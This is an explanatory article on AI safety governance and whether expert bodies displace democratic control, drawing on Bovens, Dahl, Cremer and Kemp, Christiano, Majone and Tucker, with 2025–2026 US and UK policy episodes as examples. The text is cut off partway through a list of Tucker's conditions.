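# AI safety governance and democratic control of advanced AI

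## AI safety governance and what democratic control means

AI safety governance is the collection of laws, public bodies, technical standards, codes and company policies intended to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Advanced AI, or frontier AI, usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most of this governance is recent. In November 2023, the British government announced what it described as the first state-backed institute for advanced AI safety, and legislatures, standards committees and AI companies have introduced many other measures since.

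People disagree about whether AI safety governance is compatible with democracy. Critics say it gives political choices to unelected officials and experts, and some call the result technocracy, meaning rule by people chosen for their expertise. Defenders reply that a parliament needs experts because it cannot govern a technology it has no means of inspecting. Others think both sides focus on the wrong people, because the companies or the head of the executive hold the power that matters. These positions are hard to compare without knowing which decisions they concern and what democratic control of those decisions would require.

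### The decisions at stake

The first decision about a model is whether to train it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the leading firms to slow down. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted safety measures to catch up. President Trump answered on 29 September that the US government would not limit AI development (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). That left the companies to decide whether to train new models.

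In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets federal officials vet the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before public release. Participation is voluntary for developers, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Britain's institute also tests models, but when ministers set it up, they ruled out giving it any responsibility for release decisions.

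Anthropic tightly limited who could use its model Mythos 5 because it feared the model could be used in cyberattacks, and it released a limited version, Fable 5, to the public. On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. To comply, Anthropic switched the models off for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific reason. The company believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and it argued that the software flaws found that way were minor and that rival models could find them too. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos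 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Congress did not vote on any of these steps.

Governments decide which harms their AI testers look for. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for early testing: abilities useful to criminals and weapon makers, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of human control. Effects on society included biased outputs, systemic discrimination and damage to democracy. In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute, and bias, discrimination and broader societal harms dropped out of its scope, according to Rost's comparison of six governance arrangements, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Such a change attracts less notice than the withdrawal of a popular product, but testers are unlikely to find harms they no longer test for.

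Five kinds of institution now shape these decisions. Legislatures pass statutes, such as the European Union's AI Act and California's law requiring frontier model developers to report incidents. Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and advise on their risks. Standards bodies turn a law's general requirements into technical specifications that companies can follow. Companies train the models, write their own safety policies and usually decide when to release them. The executive, meaning a president or ministers and their departments, can set up a safety institute, make an agreement with companies or, as in June 2026, force a model off the market.

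### Authorisation and accountability

Democratic control of any of these bodies has two parts, authorisation and accountability. Voters or their representatives authorise a body by giving it its power. The body is accountable if it has a duty to inform a forum, answer its questions and face consequences. The pairing goes back to the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who treated the two as the formal side of political representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* notes that neither part contains a standard for how well a representative behaves. Democratic control likewise doesn't guarantee good AI rules, because a legislature can authorise a foolish rule and hold the right people to account for it.

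A body can have either part without the other. For example, a regulator could have a clear statute behind it but members who serve for life and don't explain their decisions. A company could answer every question a parliamentary committee asks about a decision that nobody gave it the right to make.

Accountability needs a tighter definition than ordinary speech gives it, and the usual one comes from the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He describes a relation between an actor and a forum, with three conditions:

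1. Information. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum.
2. Debate. The forum can question the actor, about the facts and about whether the conduct was legitimate.
3. Consequences. The forum can pass judgement, and the actor may suffer (or gain) from it.

Publishing documents is not enough on this definition, because no particular forum has to read them or ask questions. Consultation is not enough either, because it gathers views before a decision, whereas accountability mostly comes after one. Scholars have disagreed about whether the third condition belongs in the definition. Bovens keeps it, arguing that the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He defines consequences broadly, to include a fine, a minister's resignation or a difficult appearance in front of television cameras. The forum does not have to impose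 them itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to press the minister, who presses the agency.

Nuclear inspection is a fairly clear example because inspectors deal with things they can count. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors supply the information by visiting sites, taking environmental samples and studying satellite images. Its Board of Governors supplies the debate by discussing regular reports. For consequences, the Board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Rost rates the arrangement strong on accountability, but this is one analyst's judgement, and the third condition, consequences, looks weak. The Board found Iran in breach in June 2025, years after the underlying violations, and a permanent member of the Council can veto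 action against an ally.

In that example a state gives the account and the agency receives it, but a regulator also has to give an account of itself. Bovens describes a chain in which voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants or independent agencies, while accountability runs back the other way. Everyone in the middle of the chain therefore both gives and receives accounts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, can recall a manufacturer's device, and Congress oversees the FDA. Much of the dispute over AI concerns the upper part of the chain, and is about who questions the people who test the models, write the standards or decide on release.

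The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, puts less weight on consequences because sanctions often fail. She thinks it can be more efficient to pick agents who already want what the public wants, and then ask them mainly for explanations. Her model still includes sanctions, but gives them a minor role. This is a serious argument for expert bodies, which people often join because they care about the subject. But it works only where the experts' aims match the public's, and critics of the AI safety institutes deny that they do.

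A rival meaning of democratic control largely bypasses elected bodies. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI companies and regulators hand decisions to processes such as citizens' assemblies, usually with members drawn by lot, and grades the transfer of power on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0 the company or agency decides alone. At level 1 citizens advise it on a question it chooses, and at level 2 their decision takes effect unless the company or agency vetoes it through a procedure fixed beforehand. From level 3 up, the citizens' decision is binding, and at level 5 citizens' processes also govern when and how such processes run. The paper suggests that a company might put the release of a new model at level 2. The scale is good at exposing consultations that change nothing, but it doesn't measure control by elected bodies, and a company could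 climb several levels without any parliament having a say in what it does.

### Delegation and displacement

No legislature can test a model itself, so it has to leave some decisions to others, and it matters how it does so. In *On Democracy* (1998), the American political scientist Robert Dahl argued against what he called guardianship, the old proposal to let the wise govern. He held that officials can delegate subordinate decisions to experts without ceding final control over the major ones, just as a patient can rely on a doctor's diagnosis and follow the doctor's advice without letting the doctor decide whether treatment goes ahead.

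Delegation, then, is a grant of decision power by an elected body that can set its limits and take it back. Displacement is the loss of a political choice by elected bodies that neither granted it away nor can easily recover it. Three questions tell them apart:

1. Did an elected body grant the power?
2. Can it see how the holder uses the power?
3. Can it take the power back?

The first question is about authorisation, and the second is about information and debate. The third goes a little beyond accountability into what Bovens calls control, since a legislature can rewrite a mandate or cut a budget without first hearing an explanation. A sovereign parliament can formally recover nearly any power, so the answer to the third question should depend on whether it could do so in practice, within an ordinary session, with the staff and knowledge available to it, and without the consent of whoever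 would lose the power.

A choice has been delegated when the power to make it was knowingly granted, its use can be observed, and it can be taken back. If nobody granted the power and nobody can easily recover it, the choice has been displaced, and being able to observe its use changes little. Real arrangements will often meet only some of these conditions. For instance, a parliament may have knowingly granted a power that it cannot now take back. In such cases, recording which condition fails is more informative than arguing over the label.

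Two invented cases show how the test works. In the first, a parliament passes an act creating a Model Inspection Office. The act lists the harms the office must test for and sets a threshold of estimated risk above which a model may not go on sale. The office publishes its reasons for each refusal. Its director appears twice a year before a committee that can see confidential test results. The office's powers lapse after five years unless parliament renews them. In its second year, the office blocks a model that most voters want. After a public outcry, parliament debates the matter and raises the threshold. The answer to all three of the test's questions is yes, and it would have been yes even if parliament had left the threshold unchanged and the office had continued to make unpopular decisions.

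In the second case, a minister asks a private panel of scientists to define "unacceptable model risk", for information only. One insurer adopts the definition, others follow, and cloud providers begin to require the panel's certificate from anyone who rents their computers. After four years, no developer can sell a model without it. The panel meets in private and does not answer to parliament. Parliament could legislate but would find it hard, because the panel employs nearly everyone who knows how to run the tests and thousands of contracts use its definition. Nobody has seized power, and each step was reasonable for the person taking it.

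### Three routes out of politics

A choice can leave the hands of elected bodies in three ways, and they differ in how easy they are to notice.

The most visible of these is a formal grant of power. The European Parliament voted for the AI Act, which leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies. Such a grant is delegation as long as its limits hold and the legislature can monitor its use. It becomes a problem when it is broad enough to cover uses that legislators never discussed. The directive of June 2026 was issued as an export control, but it took a consumer product away from domestic as well as foreign users. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent and grounded in technical facts. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but its point about process doesn't depend on whether it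 was right about the safeguards.

The second route is a technical framing that hides the choice. Suppose testers find that a model raises an unskilled attacker's chance of breaking into a hospital network from one in a hundred to three in a hundred, and that it also helps hospitals repair their software faster. Whether to release the model depends on how much added risk people will accept for faster repairs, which the tests cannot settle. If the testers announce only that the model "exceeds the threshold", the public sees a measurement and misses the decision built into it. Dahl argued more generally that evidence is necessary but never sufficient for judging trade-offs between ends, and that even people who agree on the ends will face real uncertainty about the means. Rost sees this happening in Europe, where standards bodies translate words such as fairness and human oversight into specifications.

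Many questions treated as technical really are technical, such as how many trials a test needs before its result means anything. The people who frame questions this way also aren't always experts. For example, the government removed bias and discrimination from the British institute's scope, for what Rost describes as political reasons.

The third route is legislative inaction, which leaves the choice to whoever already holds it. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described the US Congress in September 2026 as divided and inactive on AI regulation. Two weeks later, six companies and the president signed a voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the country would stick with self-regulation. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard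 (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the signatories promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a committee of each company's own board to read the auditors' reports. Trump also spoke of naming about ten people to oversee the whole effort.

The accord does poorly on the three questions, though not hopelessly. The Speaker of the House attended the White House meeting, but the House did not vote. The audit reports go to company directors, and the accord gives Congress no right to see them. Congress could still write the promises into law, and the signatories acknowledged that this might eventually make sense. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the president had declared that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", so Congress would probably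 have to act against his wishes, and he can veto bills.

Inaction can be consistent with democratic control. A legislature that debates a bill and votes it down has made a choice, and voters can punish or reward the members who made it. If the bill never reaches a vote, most members have no recorded position for voters to judge.

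## The case that safety experts are taking over political choices

Some critics of AI safety governance think displacement has already begun, and that experts on AI risk are gaining the power that elected bodies are losing. None of these critics sets out the whole argument, but pieced together from several of them it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Central decisions about advanced AI turn on conflicts of value that evidence cannot settle.
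2. Safety governance gives those decisions to people chosen for their technical skill.
3. Voters and legislatures cannot effectively reach those people.
4. Elected bodies would otherwise have made the decisions.

Therefore, safety governance displaces democratic control.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If evidence could settle the decisions, a vote would add little. If legislators can question and overrule the experts, they have delegated a choice and can still take it back. And if elected bodies were never going to decide, the experts have taken no power from them, though they may have taken some from the companies.

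### Decisions that evidence cannot settle

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) makes the most detailed case for the first premise. It criticises the academic study of existential risk, which covers human extinction and comparably permanent losses. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked in that field themselves, at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge. They object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines total utilitarianism (the right action produces the largest total of wellbeing), transhumanism (there is value in humans becoming something beyond the present species) and strong longtermism (in some situations we should choose whatever is best for the very distant future).

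These beliefs affect what counts as a risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the field its standard definitions, counted as an existential catastrophe any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. On that definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technical progress is an existential catastrophe, and so is extinction in a nuclear war. People who accept this will see a permanent halt to AI development as a disaster in itself, while people who reject it may think a halt is the safest choice available. Better tests of AI models wouldn't settle that disagreement.

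Cremer and Kemp use the philosopher Toby Ord as an example. In *The Precipice*, he rates AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next century. Yet he recommends research into making advanced AI share human values, and does not recommend delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. A think tank then repeated the advice to British policymakers. Cremer and Kemp suspect that the recommendation comes from either a belief that technology cannot be stopped or a wish to have it. But a person could also oppose a halt because they expect other countries to ignore it, which is a forecast that evidence can support or weaken.

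One could test the premise by asking people who accept the same estimates of risk and benefit what should be done. If they still disagree, they disagree about values. Cremer and Kemp concede that some questions would cause little argument, since almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter and most people would agree that we should avoid extinction. The premise is much stronger for questions such as how fast to develop AI, which harms to test for, and how much danger to accept in return for new medicines.

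The first premise is also true of much besides AI. *The political literacy of experts*, a paper on agencies that regulate areas such as food safety and the environment, argues that nobody can apply a term like "acceptable risk" without taking a side on contested values. Democracies have lived with such agencies for decades. So the premise gives critics a reason to watch the experts closely, but it doesn't by itself show that AI safety governance is unusually undemocratic.

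### Dahl's objection to guardians

Someone could accept all this and still prefer to leave the decisions to experts, because people who understand a technology will make wiser choices about it. Robert Dahl responds to this argument in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). According to Arms Control Wonk (2016), he had already written in 1953 that the political processes of democracy did not operate effectively on atomic energy policy.

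In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture in Chile drawn from the book, Dahl (1985) says true guardians must understand which ends are good, know which means will achieve them, and have the virtue to pursue the public good over their own. Nuclear specialists know a lot about means, but it is largely a moral question whether a country may use nuclear weapons first, which targets are permissible, and when surrender is better than fighting on. Dahl saw no reason to think specialists answer such questions better than anyone else, and he thought their training might even dull their moral sense.

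Dahl gave the example of a country choosing between two nuclear strategies. Under one, the country has a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes, nearly the whole population dies. Under the other, the country is much less likely to avoid war, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. Experts may be able to estimate the chances, though Dahl doubted that they could do so with any precision. But no one can use expertise to determine which strategy to prefer. A government would face a similar choice if it had to decide whether to let a few licensed firms build advanced AI, with a small chance of a very large failure, or let many firms build it, with frequent smaller failures.

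Dahl also used an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Respondents imagine an outbreak of flu that will kill 600 people unless the government acts. They choose between a programme that will save 200 of them and one that has a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first programme, but when the experimenters reword the options without changing their logic, most choose the second. Sophisticated respondents change their minds as often as naive ones.

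Dahl's evidence on practical judgement is thinner. His example is the American decision to put several independently targeted warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union did the same, and arms control became harder. By 1985 the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to missiles with one warhead. Many critics had predicted the trouble using little more than common sense. Dahl picked this single case because it went wrong, so it is weak evidence of how often experts err. But it shows that expert plans can rest on assumptions about how other people will behave, which outsiders can judge.

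Dahl argued against rule by guardians, a group whose authority the people could recover only by revolution. He distinguished this from delegated authority, which officials may abuse but which remains under some political control. His argument gives the staff of a safety institute no special right to decide how much risk a country should accept, but it doesn't show that anyone has made them guardians. Critics need their other premises to show that.

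### Influence and decisions

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, raised the question of who sets the agenda in "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", published in *Science* in 2023. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), they argued that the prevailing technical agenda cannot answer critical questions about how to hold AI companies accountable and govern the technology. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which considers the values of many groups. Lazar describes it in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as placing the risks of an AI system within the wider social systems it belongs to. For example, a technical test might check whether a model refuses to help a fraudster, while a sociotechnical study would also examine who is selling the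 model, to whom, and where a victim can complain.

A safety institute could address much of this complaint about a missing perspective by hiring different people and running different studies. Other critics describe something closer to a takeover. Data & Society's reading list includes a study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues of a community that connects AI safety with longtermism and effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. The community spreads its ideas through research, career advice, online forums and prize competitions, and the reading list describes the result as a monopoly on the global discussion about AI. Such a monopoly is hard to believe in the United States in 2026, where senior officials publicly attack effective altruism.

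Cremer and Kemp call their own field elitist, using the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group that random selection from the population would be unlikely to produce and that holds decision-making power. Existential risk researchers easily meet the first condition, as they come largely from a few universities and depend heavily on very rich donors. The second is harder to establish. Cremer and Kemp anticipate the objection that these people are scholars who don't decide anything, and answer that a UN Secretary-General's report has referred to existential risk, that Boris Johnson cited Ord while prime minister, and that think tanks carry the field's advice into government. In the later published version, *Democratising Risk* (2024), they add that the approach suits elites who are contributing to the risk.

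All of this is evidence that experts influence decisions, but a minister who listens to an adviser still makes the decision and can lose office over it. To establish the second premise, critics would need to find a legal mandate that lets experts set a limit, or a long run of recommendations that ministers adopted unchanged. Britain's institute is a poor example because ministers denied it any say over the release of models.

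In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that governments have not agreed how much risk from AI society should tolerate, so technologists have decided for them. But by technologists they mean mainly the industry's own labs, with safety organisations in a supporting role. To that extent, their complaint is about companies and would still apply if every public safety institute closed.

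### Could elected bodies decide instead?

Cremer and Kemp worry that talk of extinction will move AI out of ordinary politics and into national security. Governments can then justify secrecy and emergency powers, and unelected military and intelligence officials gain influence. Their precedent is the atomic bomb, which led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* similarly argues that in every nuclear-armed state, small groups of military, scientific and bureaucratic experts make policy from day to day, while parliaments, courts and citizens have little say.

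This precedent is worrying, but it fits the argument imperfectly because the final decision over nuclear weapons went to the American president, whom voters elect. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters, which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of each disaster. The study does not show that the powers caused the deaths, because a government that is already coping badly may be quicker to use them.

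The third premise depends on whether a legislature can get test results, question the people who produced them and change what they do. So far, elected executives seem able to influence the experts without much trouble. The British government changed its institute's name and narrowed its scope. The American government has twice renamed its AI testing centre, which remains inside the Commerce Department, as Kornbluh (2026) points out in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*. Neither case shows whether a parliament could have done the same against a minister's wishes. The premise may therefore be true of legislatures but false of executives, a difference that critics tend to obscure when they speak of "elected bodies".

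The fourth premise, that elected bodies would otherwise have decided, is weakest in the United States. Congress has left much of AI policy undecided, and the companies and the president have made the decisions instead. Kornbluh quotes Trump as saying on his trip to China that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI. Austin (2026) complains in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials make the important choices in private meetings. If so, removing the safety experts would leave those people in charge, with less information. The premise is more plausible in the European Union, whose parliament has shown that it will legislate on AI.

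Critics could defend a weaker version, in which legislators would have acted if experts hadn't persuaded them that the bolder options were unrealistic. Cremer and Kemp suspect that roughly this happened to proposals for slowing AI down. Showing it would require records, such as a minister's papers showing that officials dropped a moratorium because safety researchers advised them to. Cremer and Kemp have some evidence in the researchers' recommendations, but they don't trace any abandoned measure back to those recommendations.

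### The version from opponents of regulation

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, also says that unelected people are using fear of AI to get their way. He has accused a company and a network of donors of doing this.

In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is the bending of a regulator toward the interests of those it regulates. On this view, a rich company can afford lawyers and safety tests that would ruin a start-up, so it gains by frightening governments into requiring them. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, described this as the claim that safety talk is merely a commercial tactic, and thought it convenient for people who want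 AI to develop faster. Dario Amodei rejected the accusation, and the investor Reid Hoffman sided with Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

A month later Sacks turned to what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that campaign for strict regulation of AI or a halt to its development. She traces much of their money to a few donors in the effective altruism movement. By her count, these donors have spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI, and she calls the result a top-down movement with no grassroots. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Open Philanthropy, the largest of these funders, denied promoting doom and said that leaders across the political spectrum recognise the risks.

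Concentrated funding is a fair concern for anyone who values democracy, whether or not the donors are right about AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that a risk is no less real because some wealthy people believe in it. That is correct, but it doesn't address the donors' influence.

Sacks's evidence that the money changed public opinion is weak. He cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, against 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, but the two countries differ in far more than their exposure to effective altruists. Adelstein added that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, and hardly about the extinction scenarios that the donors pay to study. That reply is less convincing now, because Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*,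 cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. By then the heads of the leading AI companies were also issuing warnings, so the poll doesn't measure the donors' influence.

The larger difficulty is that Sacks's complaint doesn't fit the argument about displacement very well. He blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy", but state legislators are elected and have the power to pass laws on AI. He could still be right that a company misled them or bought undue influence. Rules that only the largest firms could afford to follow would be some evidence of that, while exemptions for small developers would be evidence against it. Sacks said in September 2026 that safety was a matter for developers and that fear of AI was becoming "a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. His alternative would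 leave the conflicts of value to company executives, who, like the donors, are unelected.

### What the critics want instead

Cremer and Kemp propose that assemblies of ordinary citizens debate policies meant to reduce existential risk, and that those policies take effect only with citizens' approval. They expect such groups to make fewer mistakes than a uniform set of experts and to veto reckless schemes. Landemore (2026) goes further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposing an assembly representing the diversity of humanity to slow the development of advanced AI. In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) accuse current governance of "technocratic reductionism" and propose giving affected groups a formal veto over high-risk uses.

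All of these proposals would increase public control, but none would return the decision to a legislature. Landemore's assembly would be independent of both national governments and AI companies. Some critics of the experts would also take the choice away from parliaments, which matters to anyone who thinks democratic control means control by elected bodies.

The critics also disagree about what safety should include. Nelson wants a broad meaning, and a US government advisory committee urged the American institute to consider "broader societal concerns" along with engineering. Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, finds the broad meaning absurd. He said in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that preventing the end of civilisation had nothing to do with diversity in generated images, and that people "very good at navigating bureaucracies"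 gained from the confusion. He and Nelson both object to insiders defining safety, but the insiders Solana objects to share Nelson's concerns.

These critics also disagree about the danger. Landemore calls advanced AI dangerously powerful. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, calls the expectation of superintelligence hype and complains that many conclusions drawn from cult-like beliefs now pass for settled fact in mainstream debate. Khlaaf and Myers West want military AI to meet stricter safety standards, while Sacks wants fewer rules for everyone. A government could not satisfy all the critics by taking power away from safety experts, because the critics would disagree about where that power should go.

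### The objection that safety advocates ask for laws

AI safety advocates accused of avoiding politics spend much of their time asking politicians to act. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) called for immediate action to protect democracy and human rights from AI that might escape human control. In 2024 safety advocates backed California's SB 1047 bill, which Wang (2024) described in *Contesting AI Safety* as the first comprehensive legislation on AI safety. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that a constant theme of his essays was the need for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. The advocates' opponents seem to take these efforts seriously. Forlini describes the Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism as an attempt to discredit fear of AI before it leads to legislation.

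Critics reply that a law can itself hand a political choice to experts. If a parliament requires companies to keep risk "acceptable" and lets a technical committee define the term, legislators do not vote on how much risk people should bear. Critics also object that safety advocates put only some questions to the public. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) argues that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is trying to build machines that replace people, that nobody voted for this, and that nobody would if asked. On this view, Anthropic decided by itself to undertake the project and now invites legislators to regulate it.

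The objection answers the charge that safety advocates want to escape politics, because people with that aim would be unlikely to bring bills to a legislature that might reject them. It doesn't answer the claim that experts end up with the power, because a law sought in good faith can still leave the hardest choices to a committee. The veto of SB 1047 is a poor example of experts displacing elected officials, because elected officials made the decision at each stage. A better example would be a law in force whose central limits were written by people legislators never see.

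## The case that democracies need expert bodies

Few legislators know enough about what AI models can do to write such limits themselves, and defenders of expert bodies start from that gap. They can accept Dahl's objection that technical skill gives nobody the right to choose a country's ends and still make three separate arguments. It matters which one they are using, because an argument for giving parliament good advisers doesn't by itself justify letting the advisers decide.

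### Citizens choose the aims

In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, the American philosopher Thomas Christiano (2015) divides the work of governing between citizens, who choose society's aims, and politicians, officials and researchers, who work out how to achieve them. This is his answer to Plato's objection that governing is skilled work and democracy puts it in unskilled hands. Citizens are "in the driver's seat" if the others pursue the chosen aims faithfully. Citizens must make those aims reasonably definite and, where two conflict, decide how much of one to give up for the other. Christiano leaves these choices to citizens because there is no publicly acceptable test of moral expertise. Some people may judge aims better than others, but any official ranking of people by this ability would be disputed and would favour the interests of whoever came top.

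*The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (Prijić-Samaržija, 2015) sets out four mechanisms that Christiano relies on to keep the experts faithful. Citizens can rely on experts who share their political aims (solidarity). People with some of an expert's training can check some of the work (overlapping understanding). For example, a parliamentary aide who knows statistics but not how to train a model can see that a tester ran too few trials. Experts attached to rival parties look for evidence that the other side has missed (competition), and experts found to be careless or disloyal lose trust and perhaps their posts (sanctions).

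Prijić-Samaržija objected that all this could work well while citizens knew nothing about it, which would leave them trusting blindly. Christiano agreed, and now thinks citizens need reasonable confidence that experts are pursuing citizens' aims, and some way to respond when they lose that confidence. He had resisted this because he feared citizens would have to learn what the experts know. Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him that the four mechanisms can also alert citizens to problems, since rival experts have good reason to speak out when someone's science is bad.

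For AI, this scheme is weakest when aims have to be traded off against each other. Legislators can easily tell a safety institute to look for dangerous models, but if they never say how much risk they would accept in return for the benefits, the institute has to decide.

### Checking what companies say

Even a parliament with clear aims has to find out whether a model meets them. The company that built the model has the model itself, the test results and many of the people who understand both. If no public employee can run the tests, legislators must take the company's word. In the dispute over Fable 5, for example, a member of Congress could not have judged from Anthropic's statement whether the flaws were minor.

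*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes what happens to a public body that lacks expert help. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its developer treated the workings as a trade secret. The court could not compel disclosure, so it required warnings to judges about the program's limitations. Journalists found large racial disparities in the predictions, and researchers later found that COMPAS did no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information. COMPAS was a simple statistical model, far easier to examine than a frontier AI model. But the people who exposed its faults did not work for the state, so the case supports independent testing more clearly than it supports a government institute.

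The argument from knowledge also has a limit that its supporters tend to overlook. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that expertise cannot justify an agency's independence. A panel of experts could publish its advice and leave the decision to politicians. Britain's AI Security Institute fits this description, since it has no say over model releases. A body with the power to block a model needs a justification beyond expertise.

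### Commitments that outlast an election

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone studied what he calls non-majoritarian institutions, public bodies that are not directly accountable to voters or their representatives. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, Majone (1998) thinks elected governments create them today mainly because they find it hard to make promises that people believe. Politicians rarely gain from policies that succeed only after the next election, and no legislature can bind the one that follows. Delegation also saves politicians from having to agree on details and lets them avoid blame. Majone doubts that they delegate only because they lack expertise, since the same politicians manage to write very detailed tax law.

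His clearest example is the regulation of public utilities. A company cannot move a waterworks once it is built, so politicians can win votes by forcing prices below the long-run cost of supply. Companies foresee this and invest too little, and customers end up with leaking pipes. Between 1907 and 1922 nearly thirty American states set up utility commissions, and some historians think they did so to stop city governments from forcing prices too low.

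A similar thing could happen with AI. Suppose most voters want dangerous models kept off the market, but a month before an election, a popular domestic company's new model narrowly fails its safety tests. The minister has strong reasons to approve it anyway, and developers who expect this will spend less on passing the tests. Those voters might then prefer that someone other than the minister make the decision.

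Insulating expert bodies from politics has drawbacks, though. Voigt notes in *Non-Majoritarian Institutions* that some political scientists accuse such bodies of strengthening populists. Rules that politicians cannot easily bend before an election are also hard to correct when they prove wrong, a serious problem in AI, where a test can become obsolete within months. Defenders can reply that parliament should set the aim and let the agency revise its methods. Majone opposes reducing agencies' independence and would address the loss of legitimacy by making them more accountable. His argument still works only for goals that voters really hold.

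### Tucker's conditions

Nearly every part of government has trouble keeping promises, so Majone's argument could justify handing almost anything to independent agencies. In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018) tries to set limits on delegation. He is concerned with agencies insulated from the day-to-day politics of both the executive and the legislature, with secure jobs for their policymakers and control over their own budgets. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his seven conditions for creating such an agency. Tucker requires that all seven be met and that wide public debate take place before the agency is created.

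The Model Inspection Office, the imaginary regulator, tests models against a statutory risk threshold. Suppose parliament now makes it independent, giving its members long fixed terms and preventing ministers from overturning its refusals.

1. The goal must be specific. "Prevent unacceptable risk" would not be. It resembles the vague American mandates that Tucker criticises, such as ensuring that energy charges are "just and reasonable". A ban on selling any model that gives an amateur substantial help in making a weapon able to kill thousands would come much closer.
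2. Society's preferences must be reasonably stable and concern a major social cost. Almost everybody opposes home-made plagues. People disagree much more about biased outputs or the pace of AI development. Tucker draws a similar contrast between financial crises, which nobody is demanding, and environmental policy, on which the public is divided.
3. There must be a problem of commitment. The minister facing an election supplies one. But Tucker means commitment to a policy that society has already settled, and in much of AI there is no settled policy to protect.
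4. The agency's tools must be likely to work, and experts outside it must be able to judge them. The office can stop a sale, but it cannot be sure that its tests find every dangerous ability, and a refusal does nothing about a model that its developer uses only in-house. There are outside experts, though many of them work for the developers.
5. The agency must not make big choices about values or the distribution of benefits, or shift political power. The office does worst here. Blocking a model may protect some people at the expense of others whom it would have helped, and may hand the market to a rival. The threshold in the statute settles part of this in advance.
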